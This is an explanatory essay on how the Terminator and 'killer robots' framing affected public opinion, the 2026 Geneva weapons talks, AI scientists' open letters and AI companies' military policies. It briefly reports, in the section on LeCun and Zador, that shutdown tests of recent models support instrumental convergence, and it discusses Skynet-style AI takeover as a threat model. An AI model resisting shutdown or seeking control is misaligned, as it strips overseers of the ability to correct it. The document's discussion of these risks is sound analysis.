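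The experiment also can't show what Americans would think if James Cameron had never made the film. Nearly everyone in the sample had known of it for decades, so one more reminder at the start of a survey could hardly add much. Even the neutral phrase "autonomous weapons" may bring Skynet to mind. But campaigners could only choose whether to remind people of the film, and the experiment is a fair test of that choice. The reminder seems to have neither helped nor hurt them with the general public.

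### What did change people's answers

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, found that opinion on autonomous weapons could shift considerably. His experiment, published in *Research & Politics*, started with a version of Carpenter's question. Without further information, 48% of respondents opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. He asked some of the other respondents to imagine that the weapons would protect American troops. He also told some that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

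Horowitz's and Carpenter's results can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because Horowitz changed what people believed the weapons could do, while Carpenter changed only what she called them. Together, the results suggest that Americans care more about whether a weapon keeps soldiers alive than about whether it is called a robot.

The two argued in 2016 about whether public opinion supported a legal case against autonomous weapons. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch had appealed to the Martens clause in the laws of war, which says that in cases no treaty covers, people remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". If most people are appalled by autonomous weapons, campaigners can use the clause to argue that the weapons are legally suspect even without a new treaty. Horowitz thought his results made it too early to make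 that argument.

Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that a survey can get almost any answer by asking leading questions. If she had told people the weapons would go haywire or slaughter civilians, she wrote, Horowitz would have been the first to complain. His scenarios covered the possible benefits and left out the drawbacks. She also thought he had misunderstood what a conscience is. Many people will approve of torture if a survey tells them it works and a bomb is ticking, but this does not mean they have no moral objection to it. In her own survey, supporters of autonomous weapons mostly wanted to protect American forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

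Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know how the arguments politicians are likely to use would affect opinion. He had left out a scenario in which the weapons performed worse than others because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, and he wanted to see how firm that opposition was. He also doubted that neutral questions were as neutral as she believed. Most people know very little about autonomous weapons and may make up an opinion on the spot. A survey will also record a pacifist's objection to all weapons as a worry about autonomy.

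Carpenter has the stronger argument about conscience, since an experiment that tells people only about military advantages cannot show how they weigh those advantages against anything else. But Horowitz is right to warn that campaigners who rely on public opposition may lose it as soon as a government says the weapons will save its soldiers' lives. A more sober name than "killer robots" would not prevent this, because the danger has nothing to do with science fiction.

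### Four countries

These experiments covered only Americans. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 510 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States. YouGov ran the survey in December 2022 and January 2023.

Respondents read short descriptions of four kinds of story about AI in war. In the first, AI gives an army smarter weapons. In the second, a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators, much as Skynet does in the Terminator films. The third raises doubts about what it means to be human, and in the fourth, machines act as companions or guardians. Most people knew all four. The story about smarter weapons had influenced people's thinking most in every country. The uprising story came second except in Japan, where 34% of respondents said that none of the stories had influenced them,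 compared with 9% in India.

The survey then asked whether and how popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons. The table shows the answers alongside earlier Ipsos polls on autonomous weapons and each government's position on new international law, both of which Bode and colleagues also report.

| Country | Did fiction influence your view of regulation? | Answered "I don't know" on how | Earlier Ipsos poll on autonomous weapons | Government's position on new law |
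|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 39% yes | 58% | 30% uncertain | Moderate |
| India | 57% yes | 50% | 56% in favour | Opposed |
| Japan | 51% unsure | 76% | 59% opposed | First "wait and see", later close to the US |
| United States | 51% yes | 42% | 55% opposed | Opposed |

Half of the Americans said that fiction had influenced them, yet Young and Carpenter found no overall effect when they reminded Americans of it. Both results could be true if fiction shaped people's views long ago, since a reminder would then change nothing. Or people may overestimate the influence. They had just answered several questions about stories, so it would have been natural to agree that stories matter, and large numbers in every country could not say how fiction had influenced them. Bode and colleagues make no firm judgement about how far fiction affects views on regulation. They do write in their conclusion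 that most French respondents felt its influence, but the figure of 39% doesn't support that.

India had the highest share of people who said that fiction had influenced them, and it was also the only country in the Ipsos polls with a majority in favour of autonomous weapons. This complicates the assumption that films turn people against these weapons. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named particular works, mostly films such as *Robot*, *2.0* and *Ra.One*, but the survey had no question about the direction of their influence. Some Indian respondents were enthusiastic, including one who praised AI for helping the army to protect people.

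Elsewhere people were mostly negative about AI, but in their own words they often worried about malicious humans or faulty machines, neither of which is the Skynet scenario. Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator image "might be less influential than widely assumed".

### The friendly Terminator at the UN

The Terminator films could also make military AI look good, although most of the people who worried about them assumed they could only make it look bad. One of the two Terminators in *Terminator 2* is a reprogrammed killing machine who protects a boy and takes orders from him. He shoots so precisely that he can stop a crowd of police officers without killing any of them.

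Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode, two of the four researchers behind the survey, found hopeful stories about machines that protect people in the statements the United States made at the UN weapons talks from 2014 to 2022. Bode and colleagues describe the "Good Terminator" in similar terms, as a machine that keeps its companions safe, carries out human decisions and uses force with superhuman precision. A government that wants to keep its options open on autonomous weapons would like to claim that they would similarly keep its soldiers safer, leave its commanders in charge and kill fewer bystanders.

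American diplomats didn't necessarily get their arguments from the film. Ronald Arkin's case for law-abiding robots came from robotics, and an official who believed him would have said much the same if *Terminator 2* had never existed. The study is better evidence for the smaller point that both sides can use popular stories about armed machines, so a delegate who opposes a ban doesn't need to avoid them.

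Opponents of a ban have also used the Terminator to suggest that the problem is imaginary, as Nils Melzer did with his slide in Geneva in 2014. As Young and Carpenter describe the argument, the public fears autonomous weapons because of dystopian fiction, so its fear is not evidence about the real weapons.

The surveys give little support to the claim that the fear comes from fiction, at least for most Americans. Even if it did, the fear could still be justified, because a person can learn from a film that it might be dangerous to let a machine choose whom to kill.

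None of these researchers surveyed diplomats, so the finding that the phrase doesn't sway the public can't settle whether the insinuation works on officials. A foreign ministry official may be more afraid of looking foolish than an ordinary citizen is.

Governments also don't necessarily follow public opinion. Most American and Japanese respondents in the Ipsos poll opposed autonomous weapons, but the American government opposed new international law and the Japanese government moved closer to the American position. If a slogan had made the American public even more hostile to the weapons, their government still might not have voted differently.

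### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026. At a review conference in Geneva in November, seven member states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting those negotiations, but the proposal failed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

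The states agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. They did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording grew weaker through the week. Early on, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. By Thursday evening the main passages were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. Friday's draft used the term "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that was. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions"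 was gone.

Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, and he blames Russia and the United States. But the news agencies also describe the result as weakened. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

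Russia went furthest, blocking the agenda on the first day and keeping out observers, including the European Union, so the other states had to continue the talks informally. The United States proposed discussing optional guidelines for five more years. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document with some binding parts and some voluntary ones, while Germany favoured an "international instrument" over a binding protocol. In the last hours, treaty supporters such as Ireland and Brazil gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

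People who followed the negotiations described the result very differently. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The agreed deadline of 2028 supports the Swiss view, but a group of experts was already working on these weapons before the conference, and any one government can still prevent the result from becoming law.

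### Why the talks are a poor test of the slogan

Solovyeva and Hynek had already blamed the lack of a treaty partly on the campaigners' alarmism, and the failure of the Geneva conference might seem to prove them right.

The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block what all the others want. If the phrase "killer robots" had persuaded 127 countries and failed only with Russia, the conference could have ended the same way. The result is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the campaign was.

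The states that resisted also had strong reasons unrelated to the phrase "killer robots". Countries that lead in developing AI weapons want to remain free to develop them, and the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command only a month earlier, as Stanciuc notes. A military that had just created such a command would be unlikely to accept a ban because campaigners said "sensor-triggered munitions" instead.

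There is also no campaign to compare it with that asked the same governments for the same treaty under a duller name. The convention's own record is a rough substitute. The CCW has produced few new rules about any weapon, so it was always likely to disappoint this campaign too. Paul Hannon, a reader who commented on Løvold's article, wrote that it had achieved nothing of substance since 1995, which is a little unfair because it adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003.

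Supporters of the name can't claim much from the conference either. Disarmament groups once dismissed the subject as science fiction, and around 100 governments, the Pope and the secretary-general now want binding rules, so the phrase evidently did not make the cause impossible to take seriously. But over the same years armies began using weapons with more and more autonomy. According to Reuters, their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East was causing alarm as the delegates met. A government that had watched those wars could have come to support a treaty without hearing the slogan, or in spite of it.

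To learn how the phrase affected governments, we would need to know why they took the positions they did. On the most important vote, a rumour went around among delegates that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If that was true, he would have refused whatever the campaigners had called the weapons.

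## Why did AI scientists who dismissed takeover campaign against autonomous weapons?

Thousands of AI scientists supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, including some who dismissed AI takeover as a film plot. These sceptics complained about the Terminator comparison as much as anyone did, but they still signed public letters about armed robots, which suggests the film had not made that subject too embarrassing to discuss.

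### The letter of July 2015

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, came to the issue because Human Rights Watch emailed him in February 2013. He writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the email puzzled him because the organisation had spent four decades investigating atrocities by humans and was now worried that robots might shoot children holding toy guns. He suggested starting with a code of conduct that would tell computer scientists not to design algorithms that can decide to kill people.

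When Russell addressed diplomats in Geneva in 2015, he tried to make autonomy less mysterious. A chess program soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before, and the program, not its programmers, calculates which pieces to take. An autonomous weapon likewise picks its targets from what its camera detects after launch, with "no evil intent, no self-awareness". Russell then appealed to the governments' self-interest, arguing that because nobody has to supervise each weapon, one attacker could release a million small ones at once, which would make them cheap weapons of mass destruction. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk very much, but the Americans and British did not.

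Russell decided to do more than present slides. The open letter that followed was his idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute helped to organise it. He and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, announced it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015.

Researchers could agree with the case against autonomous weapons without having an opinion about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) said such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". Its example was armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria, and it excluded drones whose targets a human pilot chooses. It predicted an arms race if any major power pushed ahead. Unlike nuclear weapons, these need no rare materials, so the letter expected them to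 become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach the black market. It accepted that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians, and asked only for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

They also worried about their field's reputation. They wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and "do not want others to tarnish their field by doing so", because a public backlash could deprive society of the benefits of AI. The same worry prompted many complaints about robot pictures in newspapers, but here it gave scientists a reason to speak about weapons.

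By the next day, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). Fourteen of the signatories were current or past presidents of professional bodies in the field. Russell later counted 4,667 researchers, "including almost the entire leadership of the field". Signing takes little effort, and some of these people may never have thought about the subject again. But anyone who feared ridicule could have avoided it by not signing.

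### Sceptics and worriers on one list

Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists some of the early signatories. They include Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel that wanted to tell the public how unlikely "the radical outcomes" were, and Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook. LeCun disliked seeing *The Terminator* in news coverage, and in 2017 he was pleased that fewer articles were illustrated with it. "It was always Terminator, 100 percent," he said of the earlier coverage, in The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*.

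Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, is the clearest case. In 2016 he published an article dismissing the risk from superintelligence and quoted an unnamed colleague who likened Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell (2016) objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni apologised for the comparison but held to his main point, that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data. Fifteen months after the letter came out, two of its signatories were arguing in public about whether superintelligence was a danger.

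People worried about takeover also backed the letter, including the institute that organised it. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed, as did Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, co-founders of the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk (CSER, *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, 2015). The institute later gave a reason for caring about both dangers. In *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Jones (2020) calls a weapons treaty an early test of whether countries can agree on rules for AI. If they cannot stop an arms race in autonomous weapons, Jones argues, it is hard to see how they would avoid a reckless race to build far more powerful systems.

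People from the AI-risk community did much of the organising, and the sceptics made the list more representative of the field. This counts against the idea that embarrassment kept either group away from the issue of autonomous weapons, at least in 2015.

A signature is weak evidence of what someone thought about takeover. Korbonits (2015) points out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence* that LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning, had also signed the institute's letter on AI safety in January 2015. LeCun evidently did not think that signing it committed him to worrying about takeover. We have no statement about takeover from most of the 4,667 researchers.

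### The company founders

The second letter, addressed to the UN in August 2017, came from people with businesses to protect. The signatories were 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute's press release *Killer robots* (2017). They included Musk, Hinton and Bengio, along with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind.

In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because their companies were building technology that others might turn into weapons. They warned of wars at "timescales faster than humans can comprehend", of despots and terrorists, and of hackers who might take over the weapons. They also complained that the UN's group of experts had cancelled its first meeting because a few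 states had not paid their contributions.

The founders never used the word "ban" in their letter. They asked the diplomats to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", and only the press release called for a prohibition. Fortune (2017) noticed that the letter was more cautious than its publicity. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) still presented it as a demand for a ban. Some founders may have wanted one, and others may have signed because the wording committed them to less.

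Gary Marcus, another founder who signed, was not clearly a sceptic or a worrier. Nelson's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* quotes him as writing that superintelligent machines "won't be arriving soon", but Marcus also warned that nobody yet knew how to predict or regulate what AI would do next.

### Robot armies without the rebellion

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the case against fearing an AI takeover in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Orangutans, they noted, are also intelligent but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating others. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so they argued that AI's intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set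 for it".

This reasoning answers the claim that any intelligent machine would want power for its own sake, but not the argument from instrumental convergence, which does not assume a survival instinct. Shutdown tests of recent models support the instrumental convergence argument rather than the scientists' argument.

In "Don't Fear the Terminator", Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun listed "weaponization by bad actors" among the risks worth worrying about. They complained that the Terminator scenario distracts people from "the very real risks of AI", the first being that AI "can (and almost certainly will) be weaponized". At worst, they wrote, armies of superintelligent robots might fight World War III, but the robots "will remain under our command".

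Zador and LeCun therefore took the film's robot armies seriously as a risk but dismissed the rebellion. Matthew Yglesias's imaginary safety researcher did the opposite.

Still, Zador and LeCun did little more than mention the weapons issue. They did not discuss a ban or the letter that LeCun had signed four years earlier, and their phrase "almost certainly will" sounds resigned. They presented weapons mainly as a sensible worry, to make the fear of takeover look foolish by comparison.

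Other dismissals of the time were more about timing than the film. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many of them in order to rebut them. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, compared work on the safety of future AI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Baidu, thought the distant future was too uncertain to plan for. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, thought people were mistaking progress on one part of AI for progress towards "sentient volitional intelligence". These arguments would not apply to a quadcopter that engineers could build in a couple of years. Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, later ran a newsletter item called *Killer Robots Are Here*, which treated the weapons as real and a ban as still possible, though "the door is closing fast".

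### Slaughterbots

Russell kept hearing the Skynet comparison outside AI research. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he told Crowder (2017) about meeting a very senior official at the US Defense Department. The official, who had asked his experts about the danger, assured Russell "with a straight face" that autonomous weapons would not take over the world as Skynet does. Russell had been asking about the weapons, not about a takeover. He concluded that if this official had misunderstood, probably everyone else had too.

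Russell thought a short video would make the problem clear, and wrote a page describing one. The production company Space Digital replaced most of his ideas, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the result, *Slaughterbots*. The film lasts just under eight minutes, and its drones are entirely computer-generated. In it, the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. News reports then describe attacks on members of Congress and university students that nobody can trace. Russell appears at the end to say that people can still prevent this.

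The film premiered in November 2017 in Geneva, where the UN's group of experts was finally holding its first meeting. It soon had millions of views, and many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the film's sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

Awkwardly for the campaign, Human Rights Watch had cited much the same forecast as his in *Losing Humanity* five years earlier. Russell writes that he could never understand why the campaigners gave such figures, since his colleagues in robotics were saying "18 months, tops". The longer estimate had once made the campaign sound cautious, but now it helped a government that wanted to put off the discussion.

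The disarmament campaigners had tried to keep fiction out of their case, but Russell changed tactics with *Slaughterbots*, using a film to counter *The Terminator*. According to Issues in Science and Technology, stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually began to replace Terminators in articles about autonomous weapons, though Anna Nadibaidze was still finding metallic humanoids in 2024. The small quadcopter in the stills is much closer than a Terminator to the weapons that armies use.

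### Was the film fair?

Thomas Callender of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called *Slaughterbots* a "sensationalist short film" and part of a "multimedia shock campaign" that included a website for the film's fictional arms company. *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* (Callender, 2017) argues that a ban would restrain only law-abiding countries. Callender treated the technology as real, pointing out that anyone could already buy small quadcopters and phones that recognise faces, and concluded that it was too late for a ban.

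Callender's best point was that the machines in the film do exactly what their users want, whereas some campaigners had objected that autonomous weapons would hit the wrong people. He went too far in saying that the machines appeared to respect the laws of war, because the rule he was discussing forbids attacks on civilians, and the victims are politicians and students. Russell, who was afraid of weapons that work as intended, had in any case come to think that the campaign's emphasis on accidental targeting was a mistake.

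Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, made a more serious attack on the film *Slaughterbots*. By then he was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument. He granted that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he rejected: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. Armed forces were already working on ways to jam or shoot down small drones, and chicken wire might stop the ones in the film. He added that a treaty would not prevent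 terrorists from turning a hobbyist's drone into a crude autonomous weapon.

Russell and Max Tegmark published a reply with Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn in January 2018. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* reports their argument that countries may well have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence against them is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain enough drones for a coordinated attack. Russell had already addressed home-made weapons when he spoke to Crowder. He said that a group with a few dozen drones may as well pilot them by hand, and that autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands, which require a factory. Chemical weapons are easy to make too, he said, but the treaty against them keeps large quantities off the market.

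This answers Scharre's point about hobbyists fairly well, but it does not refute his first assumption. If governments never mass-produce such drones, terrorists will have no stockpile to acquire, with or without a treaty. In the final round, Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, cited a recent attack by 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted more attacks of this kind, larger and more autonomous, but did not expect such groups to cause mass destruction. In CNAS (2018), he said the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and how institutions respond to new technology.

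Both sides had better arguments than their opening remarks suggest, and the dispute would have been much the same without *The Terminator*. Scharre called the scenario "very much science fiction", but unlike the Russian ambassador, he went on to say which assumptions he doubted.

Some people in AI safety complained that *Slaughterbots* was a distraction from superintelligence, because autonomous weapons could not cause human extinction. Turchin, who studies catastrophic risks, tested that claim with a rough calculation. If each drone costs $30 and kills one person, killing ten billion people would cost at least $300 billion, not counting the cost of delivering the drones or overcoming defences. He concluded that drone swarms alone were unlikely to be an existential risk, though they might contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war. People who rank dangers by the chance of extinction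 could therefore rank autonomous weapons lower without being embarrassed by the subject.

### Why weapons were the easier cause

In these years, *The Terminator* discredited concern about takeover among AI scientists more than it discredited concern about autonomous weapons. LeCun called fear of takeover a misunderstanding and autonomous weapons a real risk in the same article. A month later, the researchers BBC News interviewed about *Terminator: Dark Fate* expressed similar views.

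The campaign against autonomous weapons may even have benefited from the contrast with takeover fears. Soon after the 2015 letter, the philosopher Jai Galliott argued against a ban, partly on the grounds that the real worry was sentient robots. Walsh replied in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation, that the signatories had not discussed sentience at all. He wrote that a robot like Hollywood's Terminator would be very bad, but so would "stupid AI" in a weapon, and the parts for that were practically on the shelves of hardware stores. Setting the film aside made his request sound modest, so computer scientists who would never have signed a letter about Skynet could sign his.

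It is hard to say how much the contrast mattered, because the scientists had other good reasons to choose this cause. They knew how to build the components and felt responsible for them. Most of them would also lose nothing under a weapons treaty. Russell told Crowder that AI experts did not see such a treaty as a threat to their own research, just as the ban on biological weapons had not stopped biology. Taking takeover seriously, however, might have meant slowing down their own daily work. Even someone who had never seen the film could have preferred the weapons letter for that reason alone.

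The contrast was less persuasive to governments. The Pentagon official and the Russian ambassador both brought up science fiction when discussing weapons, and neither seems to have viewed the cause more favorably because scientists called it realistic. When Crowder asked whether a ban was likely within ten years, Russell put the odds at less than even. Nine years later, governments still have not agreed on one.

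Some of the scientists have since changed their minds about takeover. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio now chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. In 2025 both men signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures for the call, about four times as many as for the weapons letter. Hinton and Bengio said they changed their minds because AI was advancing much faster than they had expected. If so, they had stayed away from takeover mainly because they thought it was decades off, and *The Terminator* had little to do with it.

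## How have AI companies talked about military uses of their systems?

In August 2017 Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, signed the letter that warned the UN about autonomous weapons. A month later, a senior scientist in another part of Google urged a colleague not to mention AI when the company publicised a contract with the Pentagon.

AI companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about military work. Bad publicity can drive away customers and staff, and companies that quarrel with the Pentagon can lose contracts. Fear of seeming to believe in science fiction like *The Terminator* would be a separate motive and needs separate evidence.

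### Project Maven and Fei-Fei Li's email

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone video. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that the software could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. Google won a small share of the work in 2017. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, later assured staff that the deal was worth "only" $9 million and was "not for lethal purposes", according to Digital Journal's *Small military contract started an internal war at Google*.

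In September 2017 Google employees discussed by email how to publicise the company's role. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, told Scott Frohman, who ran defence and intelligence sales, to avoid "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". She called weaponised AI perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field and "red meat to the media", which would use it to damage Google. Fortune quotes another passage in which she wondered what would happen if journalists took up the theme "that Google is secretly building AI weapons".

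*The New York Times* revealed the email in May 2018. Li told the newspaper that it was "deeply against my principles" to work on any project she thought would weaponise AI. She may well have believed that Maven would not. But she said this after the email became public, so it is weaker evidence of her motive than the email.

The published passages of Li's email don't mention *The Terminator*, Skynet or science fiction, although the email looks like an example of an AI scientist avoiding military AI because of the film. Aaron Pressman, who wrote Fortune's newsletter, introduced the comparison. Directly after quoting Li, he wondered whether people thinking about the future of AI should picture Schwarzenegger's Terminator or hear the computer voice from *Star Trek*.

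Li also feared that people would believe the story, whereas the disarmament groups in 2009 had feared that people would laugh at autonomous weapons. The story was plausible because Google had a contract with the Pentagon. Her stated concern was Google's reputation, but the contract probably mattered too, since she was writing to the man responsible for selling to the military. Films and two years of open letters from scientists may both have helped to make weaponised AI such a sensitive topic, and Li did not say which she had in mind.

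She wanted to leave AI out of the publicity while Google went on supplying it to the military, so her advice did not cause anyone to neglect military AI either.

### The protest and the pledge of 2018

By 4 April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking Google to leave Maven, and eventually about 4,000 did. About a dozen resigned. One departing engineer wanted a meeting room named after Clara Immerwahr, a chemist who had objected to the use of science in war and took her own life in 1915.

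Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that the world would be better off if armed forces worked with Google as well as with traditional defence contractors. Pressman thought this argument could justify almost anything.

In May ICRAC, the scientists' network that had called for a norm against autonomous weapons, published a letter supporting the employees, and hundreds of academics signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* (2018), they asked Google to end the Maven contract and to promise not to develop military technologies or let armed forces use the personal data it had collected. They also asked it to pledge not to help build autonomous weapons and to support a ban on them.

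ICRAC's members knew that Maven was not an autonomous weapon. Lucy Suchman, who helped write the letter, worried most that the American drone programme would rely even more on profiling and "guilt by association". She was objecting to software that classifies people as suspects, which does not resemble the Terminator. The academics who had campaigned longest against killer robots were therefore also willing to discuss less dramatic kinds of military AI.

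In early June, Google told employees that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019 (Beavers, 2018, *Artificial intelligence debate flares at Google*). On 7 June it published its *AI Principles*, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

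Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, told customers that Google would not pursue certain government contracts. But chief executive Sundar Pichai said the company would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

Google's pledge was looser than the headlines suggested. It probably would not have excluded Maven, because the software's principal purpose was to label video, and people can disagree about how directly that facilitates injury. Peter Asaro, the ICRAC philosopher who said that campaigners had left out the Skynet angle, thought the surveillance clause was also open to interpretation. In Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, he pointed out that governments dispute the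 international norms on espionage and drone surveillance. Google might accept another project like Maven, depending on how it interpreted those norms. Google also wrote in the principles that its list of excluded uses "may evolve".

Concern for Google's reputation first led Li to recommend silence, and nine months later it led the company to publish a rule about weapons. Neither action depended on anyone at Google being embarrassed by a film.

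### What became of Google's pledge

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, and Fortune (2025) confirmed that the wording on weapons and surveillance was gone. Hassabis, who had signed the founders' letter in 2017, was one of the two executives who announced the new principles.

Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, explains the change in general terms, saying that AI had become as common as mobile phones, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that there was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". The executives argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". Google replaced the list with a promise to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks".

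Google's post withdrew a promise about weapons without using the word "weapon". Someone following Li's old advice would have written much the same text. Google's motives were probably also the same as before. The post refers to national security work, and a company that wants such work has little to gain from reminding its staff about Maven.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

In 2026 Anthropic argued publicly with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons, though it did not oppose military AI. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

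By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The rules had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not directly see how the military used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

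Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February and gave different reasons for the two exceptions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". His objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would endanger American troops and civilians. He had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted. He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he left open the possibility that Anthropic would supply them later.

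His statement mentions neither AI takeover nor the film. Because Anthropic is known for worrying about takeover, the omission resembles the disarmament campaigners' decision to leave out Skynet, though the company may not have been thinking of the film at all. Anthropic still raised the underlying problem in court. Drawing on the company's evidence, the court wrote in its order that models like Claude sometimes give answers their developers did not intend, and that the danger grows when a model acts with little human supervision. Those concerns are much of what researchers find worrying about Skynet.

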